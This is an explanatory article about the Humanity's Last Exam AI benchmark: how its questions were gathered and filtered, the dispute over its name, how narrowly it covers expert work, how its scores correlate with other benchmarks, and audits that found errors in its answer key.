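# Is Humanity's Last Exam Misnamed, and What Would a Final Test of AI Look Like?

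## What is Humanity's Last Exam, and what does its name claim?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of 2,500 hard academic questions that researchers use to measure how much AI models know and how well they reason. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, released it in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most of these specialists were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The subjects range from category theory to hummingbird anatomy, and every question has one short answer that a computer can check.

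The name drew comment from the first weeks, and some readers took it to mean that AI would soon be able to pass every test. The organisers made a much smaller claim in their paper, and they dropped even that from a later version.

### Why the organisers wanted a harder exam

HLE is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI models. Appleton's introductory note, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), lists a few others. HumanEval tests how well models write code. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) covers 57 academic subjects with multiple-choice questions. One MMLU question that a good medical student ought to get right, reprinted in Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), asks which of four patterns describes how people inherit malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetics.

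The MMLU benchmark was once difficult for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. By January 2025 the best models scored above 90%, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the exam, gives this as the reason for building a new one. MMLU had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so near the top that it no longer told them apart. If one model gets 91% and another 92%, the gap may come from a few badly worded questions or mistakes in the answer key, so it is weak evidence that one model is better.

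Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, helped create MMLU. In *When AI passes this test, look out*, DT Next's reprint of Kevin Roose's January 2025 New York Times column, Hendrycks told Roose that the idea for a successor came from a conversation with Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI he advises on safety. Hendrycks recalled that Musk had looked at the MMLU questions and said, "These are undergrad level. I want things ..."

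### How a question got into the exam

The organisers collected questions from experts through the autumn of 2024, as Scale AI said when it published the first results. The fullest account of the process is the version of the paper published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which may have mattered more to many academics than the money.

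Contributors had to submit each question with its answer, a written solution, the subject, and their own name and institution. The question had to be their own work or a non-trivial synthesis of published information, and they could draw on unpublished research. It needed a single known, short answer that a program could check and that nobody could find with a quick search. The rules excluded matters of interpretation and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

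Before human reviewers saw a question, the organisers tested it on several of the leading AI models of the day and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Under this rule, called the model filter, every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong. Phan and colleagues allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since a model can guess. In the *Nature* version, the models had to do worse, on average, than random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The two versions are much the same, because five models guessing at random among five options would average one correct answer.

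The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and fewer than one in five, about 13,000, produced a question that the models failed to answer correctly. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by altering the number of answer choices. One question could therefore account for several attempts, so people probably tried well under 70,000 separate questions.

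Human reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question received one to three reviews against a standard rubric, mainly to help contributors improve it. This round produced around 6,000 candidates. In the second, the organisers and expert reviewers approved the questions for the exam.

A question could stump the models and still be rejected. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), a contributor describes asking the models to calculate hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 3 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³, or 108, and the numbers grow very quickly. Some fairly low ones stumped every model, but the human judges ruled the question too simple. He submitted a later question with a note explaining why it was not too simple, and the judges accepted that question. The episode suggests that the organisers wanted questions that were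 hard for models and also looked hard to an expert, so exposing a weakness in arithmetic was not enough.

An early version of the preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes an exam of 3,000 questions. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report problems, and the public set now has 2,500. They also hold back a private set to catch models that are overfitted to the public questions. If a model does well on the public set and clearly worse on the private one, its developers have probably trained it on the published material, deliberately or not.

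### What the questions look like, and who marks them

About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest require an exact answer, such as a number or a short phrase. Around 14% of all questions require the model to use an image along with the text.

The best-known sample question is about hummingbirds, and it is hard to follow at first mostly because of its vocabulary. Hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in a flat sheet of tendon where the muscle that pulls the tail down attaches. The question asks how many pairs of tendons this bone supports. Someone who has dissected hummingbirds could answer immediately, but intelligence alone may not be enough to work it out.

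Other questions need hardly any specialist knowledge. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) published one that asks the solver to suppose that cats eat mice, dogs are strictly carnivorous, mice are vegetables, and dogs are cats. The solver must then say how many subsets of these four sentences are inconsistent. All four together are inconsistent, because dogs that are cats would eat mice, which are vegetables, and a strict carnivore does not eat vegetables. The solver still has to work out whether any smaller subset is inconsistent too.

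Each model under test writes out its reasoning and a final answer, which o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, compares with the answer key. A simple text comparison would fail to recognise that 0.5 and ½ are the same answer. Each tested model also gives its confidence in its answer, from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model gets about half the questions right among those where it gives 50% confidence.

The first models the organisers tested did badly on both accuracy and calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with a calibration error (roughly, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 89%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.1% right, and OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%.

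These first scores were bound to be low because the organisers had thrown out the questions that models could answer, and the *Nature* version acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design. The scores are therefore not a neutral measurement of what the models could do. The models scored above zero mainly because their answers vary between runs, so a model sometimes correctly answers a question that it or another model got wrong during the filtering. For the same reason, the paper warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

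The organisers also filtered the questions against some models but not others. The question-writer sweenesm pointed out in *sweenesm's Shortform* that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out after the deadline for prize submissions, so the organisers cannot have used them to screen most of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%, slightly higher than o1, but it took only the questions without images, so the comparison is rough.

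### From "Last Stand" to "HLE"

Humanity's Last Exam was originally called "Humanity's Last Stand". According to DT Next, the organisers discarded that name because it was overly dramatic.

In the preprint, Phan and colleagues described HLE as "designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", covering a wide range of subjects. The qualifiers narrow what the name claims. "Closed-ended" excludes any task whose result somebody has to judge, prove or try out, and "academic" excludes most of what people do for a living. "Of its kind", together with the broad coverage, leaves room for specialised exams such as FrontierMath, an existing mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. "Designed to be" states only an aim.

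The same preprint later says that HLE might be the last academic exam that models need, but that it is "far from the last benchmark for AI". The preprint therefore already accepts the objection that more AI tests will follow HLE.

The word "last" is harder to defend. The organisers built HLE because earlier benchmarks had saturated, and they expected models to improve quickly on this one too. A commenter in a February 2025 Hacker News discussion, *Humanity's Last Exam* (listed under mlinsey, 2025), complained that the word defeats the premise that tests have to keep pace with the technology. The claim holds only if HLE is set at a level where a harder exam of the same sort would be impossible or pointless, which is roughly what defenders of the name argue.

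The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 dropped most of this language. The title changed from "Humanity's Last Exam" to "A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities", and "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" became "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". The paper introduces HLE as "originally defined as Humanity's Last Exam" and says that it will use only the initials. The discussion no longer includes the sentence about the last academic exam. It instead states an intention for HLE to "hasten the transition towards a new class of benchmarks" for more dynamic and open-ended abilities.

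The paper does not explain the changes. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature*, one of its many co-authors calls the new title "more generic" but gives no reason for it either. The journal's editors may have asked for a plainer title, or the authors may have had second thoughts about "final". The *Nature* version no longer claims that HLE is the last of anything, but people still use the old name, and it remains in the exam's web address.

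### The case for the name

Vincent Ginis, Andres Algaba and Brecht Verbeken, three researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who contributed questions, defended the name most boldly. Writing for the university the week after the release, they called it "anything but an exaggeration". Drawing on their experience of writing questions, they said that existing tests were running out, that academics found it extraordinarily hard to write questions the models could not answer, and that perhaps nobody in Belgium knew the answers to some of the questions that survived. They compared the moment to 2016, when the Go champion Lee Sedol had to accept that a machine had beaten him.

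This is good evidence that such questions had become hard to write, but not that the supply was nearly exhausted. About 13,000 questions got past the models within a few months, and the models then failed more than nine in ten of those in the finished exam. The argument depends on a plausible forecast that writing such questions, already hard in late 2024, would be even harder against the next generation of models.

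The three also write that HLE is perhaps even more an exam for humanity than for AI, because people now have to decide how to live with machines that surpass them in one field after another. On that reading, "last" has little to do with benchmarks. Texas A&M University (2026), in an article about Tung Nguyen, its own contributor to HLE, concedes that the name is "apocalyptic" but says it is not meant to suggest the end of human relevance.

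Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defended the name more precisely, saying that HLE is very likely to be the last general knowledge benchmark that humans both write and score. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, relayed his view in February 2025 and added that people would have to rely on AI to write the questions for a harder test.

The half of this about scoring was out of date when it appeared, since o3-mini was already scoring the answers. Humans wrote the questions and the answer key, so the half about writing is the one that matters. It depends on HLE being close to the hardest exam that people could set, and there is some reason to doubt that. Kevin Zhou, a particle physicist at Berkeley who had three questions accepted, told Roose that all of them were "along the upper range of what one might see in a graduate exam". That is difficult, but physicists know how to set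 harder problems. The organisers also collected the questions from volunteers over one autumn, and most winners received modest prizes. A longer and better-funded effort might well have produced a harder exam without any help from AI.

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion made a neater argument. The exam is called "Humanity's Last Exam" and not "AI's Last Evaluation", and the commenter took the difference to be deliberate. The commenter argued that further tests of AI will certainly come, but a harder one will either not be an exam, in the sense of a list of questions with single correct answers, or will ask things that no human can answer. The examples given of tests that are not exams were playing chess really well, curing a disease, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was then unsolved.

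The argument gives "last" a sensible meaning without making HLE the end of testing, but it leaves out the difference between a hard exam and the hardest possible one. Humans know a great deal that is not in HLE, so someone could always write another 2,500 questions about what the first contributors left out. Whether the results would provide much new information is a separate question.

### The narrow claim and the broad one

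In the preprint, the name stands for the narrow claim that once models can pass HLE, nobody will need another broad academic exam made of closed-ended questions. That claim would be false if someone wrote a new exam of the same kind and found that it distinguished between models that HLE no longer could.

Much of the public hears a broader claim, that HLE is the last test of AI altogether and that a model which passes it will have matched the human mind. The press encouraged this reading. The day after the release, Brooks (2025) told readers in *Can AI Pass Humanity’s Ultimate Intelligence Test?* that HLE aimed to be the ultimate test of human-like reasoning, creativity and problem-solving. A year later, an article from the University of Sydney (2026) was still arguing against commentators who saw such benchmarks as charting a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that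 can do any task at a human level.

The organisers' papers do not support the broad claim. The *Nature* version states that high accuracy on HLE "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence", and that the exam tests structured academic problems rather than open-ended research or creative work. The organisers were less careful in the press, where Hendrycks told Roose that the aim was to estimate how far AI can "automate a lot of really difficult intellectual labor". A score on closed-ended questions supports that estimate only if being able to answer such questions makes someone able to do the work.

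Zhou, who wrote some of the questions, did not think so. He told Roose that "a big gulf" separates taking an exam from working as a physicist, and that an AI able to answer his questions might still be no help in research, where nobody has laid out the problem in advance.

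## How much of human expertise does the exam cover?

Zhou's point about the gap between exams and research is part of a wider complaint that HLE measures only a narrow part of what experts know and do. Some critics object to the mix of subjects and others to the kind of question. The exam's own documents support much of both objections, though the kind of question matters more.

### The mix of subjects

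The questions come from more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet, marine biology, chess and law. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the organisers' paper, groups them into eight categories.

| Category | Share of the exam | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 |
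| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 |
| Physics | 9% | 225 |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 |
| Other | 9% | 225 |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 |
| Engineering | 4% | 100 |

Scientific and technical fields make up at least 82% of the exam. A model could score 41% by answering only the mathematics questions correctly, and 91% while getting every humanities and social science question wrong. The 225 or so questions in the humanities and social sciences must represent history, philosophy, economics, psychology, literature and many other disciplines, so some can have only a handful each.

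The weighting of subjects affects how models compare. Phan and colleagues give results by subject for the questions without images, on which o3-mini scored 13.4% overall and DeepSeek-R1 8.5%. o3-mini led in mathematics, 18.6% to 9.1%, but DeepSeek-R1 led in the humanities and social sciences, 10.4% to 5.2%. If all eight categories counted equally, o3-mini's overall lead would shrink from 4.9 points to about 1.5. DeepSeek-R1 answered only roughly twenty humanities and social science questions correctly and o3-mini roughly ten, so chance may explain part of that difference.

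The organisers say they deliberately emphasised mathematics to test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas", and the *Nature* version acknowledges that the exam leans towards science and mathematics. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, an essay from EvalEval, a community of researchers who study how people evaluate AI, raises the possibility that the tilt came from who contributed, from the prizes, or from the wish for difficult questions that a computer could mark. The need for computer marking probably played some part, since hard mathematics problems often have a number as their answer, which is rare for hard history problems.

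### What the reviewers turned away

The instructions to the human reviewers, which Phan and colleagues print in an appendix, reveal more about the exam's limits than the list of subjects does. In the first round, reviewers scored each question from 0 to 5, and a 0 meant that the organisers should discard it. The instructions steered reviewers away from:

- requests to give a proof, explain why something happens or provide a theory, which were usually worth a 0
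- questions about morality or about what is ethical, also worth a 0
- questions that depend on personal interpretation
- questions with no known answer and no way to find one
- questions in any language but English, which got a 1 and a request for a translation.

The instructions exclude proofs, explanations and theories for the practical reason that "we cannot evaluate them properly". But proofs are the main thing mathematicians produce, so the exam leaves out the central activity of mathematics, even though the subject makes up 41% of it. A solver may well need something like a proof to find the right number, but may also find it by spotting a pattern.

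Questions must be written in English, but they can test knowledge of other languages. One sample question is about syllables in Biblical Hebrew, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. The rule still excludes scholars who cannot write good English and any task that consists of arguing or composing in another language.

In some fields the organisers found ways to make questions markable. A question about law could include a date, such as "as of 2024". For philosophy and psychology, reviewers usually checked that the contributor's explanation cited a book, a paper or a standard theory. This gives the question a definite answer, but it also makes the question more about what the literature says, when a philosopher's job is often to find out what is wrong with the standard theory.

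Marking narrows the exam's coverage further because it assesses only the final answer. The grading model, o3-mini, is instructed to consider only whether an answer matches the key and not to try to solve the problem. A model therefore gets full marks for a correct answer reached through bad reasoning and may get none for a good solution with an error in its last line.

The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel, in *Why “humanity’s last exam” will ultimately fail humanity*, objected to this approach while the organisers were still collecting questions. Hendrycks had written to him about the project, and Siegel replied with five astrophysics questions that he thought the format could not accommodate. One was to explain, citing observations, why mergers of white dwarfs (the dense remains of dead stars) account for a certain type of supernova better than a rival theory does. Another was to describe what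 four named physicists contributed to the theory of cosmic inflation before Alan Guth's famous paper on it. Siegel argued that a good answer requires a person to introduce the subject, identify the relevant issues, work out which factors dominate and draw a conclusion. He considered those steps a truer test of competence than the final answer.

The reviewer instructions confirm that Siegel was right about the supernova question, which begins with the words "Explain why". But he assumed the exam was multiple-choice, and about three-quarters of the finished questions are not. One of his five questions, about the shape of a region inside a black hole, seems to have a short answer that the exam could have accepted. Siegel also expected that memorising enough facts would be enough to pass. The organisers' demand for original questions makes that harder, at least where a question requires reasoning.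 It helps less with questions that depend on a single fact, such as the hummingbird question.

### A physicist's week

Physics ought to suit an exam like this better than most professions, since so much of it is calculation. Roose's column, which DT Next reprinted, includes an HLE question about a block that slides along a rail with a rod and a weight attached. The solver has to work out how the tension in the rod differs between two positions. In the question, the rail has no friction, the rod has no mass and the first push is infinitesimally small. A physicist with a real machine would have to decide whether to ignore the friction, the rod's mass and the push, which can be the hardest part of the problem.

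In an ordinary week, a theoretical physicist might do several of the following.

| Task | Can an HLE question reach it? |
|---|---|
| Recall a known result or the right standard method | Yes |
| Carry a long calculation through to a definite answer | Yes |
| Find the mistake in a colleague's argument | Partly: somebody must already know the mistake |
| Reduce a messy situation to a problem simple enough to solve | Partly: the question usually supplies the simplifications |
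| Write and run a simulation | No: reviewers marked down questions that needed code |
| Decide whether a surprising new result is true | No: the exam needs an answer that is already known |
| Choose a problem worth several months of work | No: there is no single correct choice |
| Write a paper and respond to referees | No: somebody has to judge the result |
| Supervise a student | No: it depends on a relationship over time |

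The number of rows does not show how important the tasks are, and some physicists spend most of their time on calculations. The tasks also depend on each other, since someone who did not know the established results could hardly judge a new one. An exam that covers only the tasks at the top of the table therefore still tests something the other tasks require. It would cover less of an experimental physicist's job, which also includes building equipment and finding out why it has stopped working.

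### From expert questions to expert ability

Psychologists say a test of something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. For AI benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how far a score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The study used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. HLE's reliance on exam questions is therefore normal for the field.

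Inferring expert ability from a high HLE score requires assuming, among other things, that a model which can answer these 2,500 questions could also answer other expert questions. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the organisers chose the questions. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, in which researchers divide a field into parts and draw questions from each. HLE's organisers instead collected questions from volunteers and kept those that the models failed. To show what can go wrong, Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results there would not predict how well it handles large numbers. HLE may have a similar gap, because its second-round reviewers marked down questions whose only difficulty was a large calculation.

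The argument also assumes that someone who can answer expert questions can do an expert's work, and this is its weakest point. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, illustrate the problem with the American bar exam. A student who does well on it will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass is also useful on the job. A language model can do well without being able to counsel a nervous client or use professional judgement in ambiguous situations. They conclude that for AI the exam "measures only performance on the test itself".

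The comparison with lawyers holds whether or not machines understand anything. Examiners can leave most of a lawyer's job out of the exam because they can assume that candidates have many of the other abilities the job requires. A law graduate who knows the rules of contract can almost certainly also hold a conversation, remember yesterday's meeting and notice that a client is upset. Examiners can't assume the same of an AI model, because its strengths and weaknesses come in different combinations from a person's.

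But Riemer and Peter's conclusion is too strong. Researchers can investigate whether exam scores predict anything beyond the exam, and the evidence suggests that they do to some extent. Riemer and Peter also argue that a language model's intelligence consists only of language, with "nothing underneath". This claim is much more contentious, and their example does not depend on it.

HLE is also an odd measure of expertise because experts specialise. A person who can dissect a hummingbird usually cannot do category theory, and almost any expert would fail the exam as a whole despite being excellent at their job. A high score therefore reflects a breadth of knowledge that no individual expert has, but not necessarily the depth and judgement that make somebody an expert.

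The *Human-Centered Critique* from EvalEval describes a hypothetical job candidate who could answer most of HLE without looking anything up, and considers which of five jobs the score would help them get: quantitative analyst in finance, software engineer, physics tutor, writing partner for fiction, or customer service agent. The candidate looks strong for the first three, although those jobs also require communication, collaboration and the ability to handle badly defined problems. The score is much less relevant to the last two.

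The exercise is a good check on enthusiasm, but it also shows that the exam has some value. An employer hiring a physics tutor would be right to prefer the candidate with the high score, other things being equal. The essay credits HLE with careful review, questions that are hard to look up, and prominently reported calibration figures. It recommends using the contributors' written solutions to identify the skills each question requires, such as factual recall, deduction or spatial reasoning, and reporting a profile for each model. This would make the scores more informative, though they would still not cover skills that none of the questions require.

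### Hard questions and important ones

The model filter makes the sample even less representative, because models tend to be best at whatever appears often in their training text, which is likely to include the facts and methods that every practitioner uses. A question about the usual treatment for a common illness would probably have been rejected as too easy, even though doctors need to know the answer. The people who write medical licensing exams try to cover what a doctor needs to know, whereas HLE's organisers kept the medical questions that models could not yet answer.

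The organisers recognised some of this danger. They warn in the appendix that questions which only stump models "could simply be adversarial to models without testing advanced knowledge", and give this as the reason for the two rounds of human review. Reviewers looked for questions that were precise, original, interesting and difficult, usually at graduate level. Trivia was acceptable if it was hard enough, and the standard for "graduate level" was less strict outside science and engineering. Neither of the two scoring guides covers whether the answer matters to anyone in the field.

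The prizes may have pushed contributors the same way. To win $5,000, a contributor had to write a question that beat the models and impressed the judges, and an obscure detail or a convoluted puzzle might do both. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* raises the concern that contributors wrote questions that were "hard for hardness' sake". In one of its sample questions, the solver has to find the largest sphere that fits in a package shaped like a quarter of a sphere, 250 cm across, choosing from spheres whose diameters go up in steps of 0.01 cm. The tiny steps serve mainly to produce a single numerical answer. The essay does not count how many questions are like this, so the effect of the prizes remains a reasonable suspicion.

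An obscure question can still be a good test. If few people have written about a problem, a model is less likely to have memorised the solution and may have to reason its way there. Phan and colleagues say they deliberately included questions based on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders find hard to check in the literature. Such knowledge is part of expertise, and ordinary exams usually leave it out. But a correct answer that draws on it earns the same credit as a correct answer to a trivia question.

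### What short answers make possible

The organisers' simplest reply is that their papers claim only to measure closed-ended academic ability. Most objections about missing tasks carry little weight against that claim, but they still apply to the exam's name and to Hendrycks's remark to Roose about automating intellectual labour.

Short answers are also much easier to grade. If HLE consisted of 2,500 proofs and essays that each took an expert half an hour to mark, grading a single model would take 1,250 hours. Researchers would test few models, and the experts would disagree about some of the marks. With short answers, anyone can test a new model on the day it comes out and get a result that others can reproduce. Most benchmark designers make the same choice. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 13.0%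 used human ratings.

The format also allows some questions of judgement. Phan and colleagues explain that contributors sometimes used multiple-choice questions to ask for the most plausible of several explanations when nobody could be certain of the truth. A solver has to weigh the explanations much as a researcher would, but doesn't have to come up with them.

None of this shows that a high score means anything outside the exam. To show that it does, defenders need evidence that models that do well on HLE also do well on other tasks.

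### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Different benchmarks rank AI models in quite similar orders. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

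This much agreement makes it possible to summarise many tests in one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for placing different benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a scale of this kind. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

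*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most useful evidence about HLE itself. It analyses a public leaderboard from July 2026, covering 421 configurations of AI models and 12 benchmarks. The same model can appear several times with different reasoning settings. Eight of the benchmarks test skills such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and instruction following. The other four, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work or multi-step tasks for AI agents. One of these is GDPval, which Riemer and Peter mention as a more realistic alternative to academic exams.

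Among the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores move together. A single factor was enough by a rule Zhu had set in advance, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate group. Zhu also predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 accounted for about 77% of the differences between models.

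This is some evidence against the view that exam results are only about exams. It is not quite a direct test, because Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from 11 others that included the remaining three economic ones, not from academic tests alone.

In a more detailed analysis by Zhu, HLE also seems to have more in common with work-like tasks than an ordinary science exam does. Zhu removed the effect of release dates and split what was left into three factors, which correspond roughly to practical work, academic knowledge and hard reasoning in physics. HLE's loadings, which measure how closely it goes with each factor, were 0.49 on hard reasoning, 0.32 on practical work and 0.28 on academic knowledge. GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, had loadings of 0.95 on academic knowledge and 0.01 on practical work. These results are only a hint, since Zhu's own rule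 did not justify using three factors.

Much of the agreement between tests arises because newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are strongly correlated among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher when a comparison includes models released years apart, and in Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor.

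Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for size, but it remained well above zero. Such adjustments also remove some real gains, because newer models have improved in ways their users notice.

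The HLE score is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two models from different years is better in general. For that comparison, Riemer and Peter's statement that the exam tells people in writing or customer service "almost nothing" about which model to use is too strong. It is much closer to the truth when both models were released in the same month, and their advice to try models on one's own tasks is sensible then. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second pattern in the scores, in which some models are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. A buyer who looked only at the overall ranking would miss this.

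Correlations also show only how the models rank, not how good any of them is. Every model could be too weak at research to be useful, even if those with higher HLE scores were better at it. For example, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found one general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then gave a smaller group of models some tests that psychologists use with people. In one test, the player had to search a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any already known to be empty. Eleven human participants scored about 0.98 out of 1 when they could see their earlier moves. Several of the models, given the same record, scored close to zero on the harder version with images.

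The correlations also depend on which tests are compared. *ADELE technical blog*, a post about a project that analyses what abilities tests require, notes that different studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities in AI models. It attributes the disagreement partly to changes in the models and partly to sets of benchmarks that are too small and too similar to represent the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers can only correlate skills that someone has already scored. None of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's data measures how well a model chooses a research problem or supervises a student, so the agreement between them is not evidence about those parts of a physicist's work.

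## How many of the answers are right, and have AI models passed?

All of these comparisons assume that HLE's answer key is correct. Reviewers disagree about how many answers are wrong, but every check has found quite a few errors. This affects what counts as passing, because even a model that answers every question correctly will lose marks wherever the key is wrong.

### The chemistry and biology answers

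FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, published the best-known audit in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. An agent named Crow compared the official answers with published research, and independent specialists took part in the review. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, and supported about 50%. About 20% were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

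One question that FutureHouse criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made around that time. They have made only a few atoms of it, and it decays in about a millisecond. Chemists expect it to be a fairly reactive solid, so it may be neither noble nor a gas. A sensible chemist would probably answer radon, which would be marked wrong.

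Errors like this got through partly because the review was quick. Experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers' instructions, printed by Phan and colleagues, allowed reviewers to skip a full check of a contributor's solution if it would take more than five minutes. This rule is understandable, since solving all 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers would have taken 26,000 hours at two hours each.

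FutureHouse audited about 13% of the exam, so it found fewer than a hundred contradicted answers among the 2,500. Its method suits biology, where the evidence is mostly in papers, but would help little with mathematics. The method may also be too harsh on questions that draw on a contributor's unpublished experiments. FutureHouse builds the kind of agent it used, so it had some interest in showing how much the agent could find.

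### The organisers' reply

The organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own checks in a revised version of their preprint. They had students from leading American universities solve two rounds of 200 questions in full. When a student's answer differed from the key, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. After the first round, the organisers removed or rewrote other questions with similar faults, then drew a new sample. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%.

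The organisers also had several reviewers look at questions in biology, chemistry and health, the area FutureHouse had criticised, and found disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question with even one dissenting reviewer would have raised the figure to 25%. They preferred the lower number because one reviewer often knew something the others did not, such as a decades-old paper that settled the matter.

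So the two sides are closer than they look from their headline figures. The organisers' 25% is just outside FutureHouse's margin of error, and most of the remaining dispute is about how many experts have to object before a question counts as bad. Counting every lone objection will reject some good questions, since reviewers make mistakes too. Talking until everyone agrees will probably keep some bad ones, because the author knows the question best and has a reason to defend it.

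The 15.4% disagreement rate could also be higher or lower than the true error rate. Some of the disputed questions may be sound ones that the students misunderstood, and students who made the same mistake as a question's author would miss the error. With a sample of 200 questions, chance alone could move the estimate by about five points in either direction.

### A check of the whole exam

In February 2026, a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a check of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts separately judged each question, its official answer and the contributor's worked solution. Several leading AI models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to identify suspicious cases, such as questions that strong models always failed. Alibaba's own experts then passed a question only if they had positive grounds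 for thinking that both the question and the answer were sound.

Of the questions, 668 passed this strict procedure unchanged. Two independent groups of experts then proposed repairs to the others without changing what each question was meant to test. The team accepted revised versions of 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some of the uncertain questions depend on unstated assumptions or on specialist knowledge that the team lacked, and the experts could not agree on others.

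More than 27% of HLE's answers are correct, because many questions in the revised group had faults only in the worked solution, which the graders never use. Others had errors of notation. The uncertain group exists partly because the team chose to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. Most questions from other fields that did not pass at first were placed in the uncertain group.

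The paper's results allow a rough estimate of how many questions were revised in ways that could affect a score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the questions whose wording or official answer the team had changed, and 9.95 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If only the changed questions moved the total, they must make up about 9.95 ÷ 38.0, or 26%, of that exam, which is about 560 questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The team must have corrected fewer plainly wrong answers than that, though the uncertain questions probably include more.

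Some of the corrected answers had been wrong. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the answer key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve's nucleus is.

Another case is more arguable. In speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because chips carry out the two calculations slightly differently. The revised answer, exactly 1, is right in theory, but the contributor seems to have had a real machine in mind.

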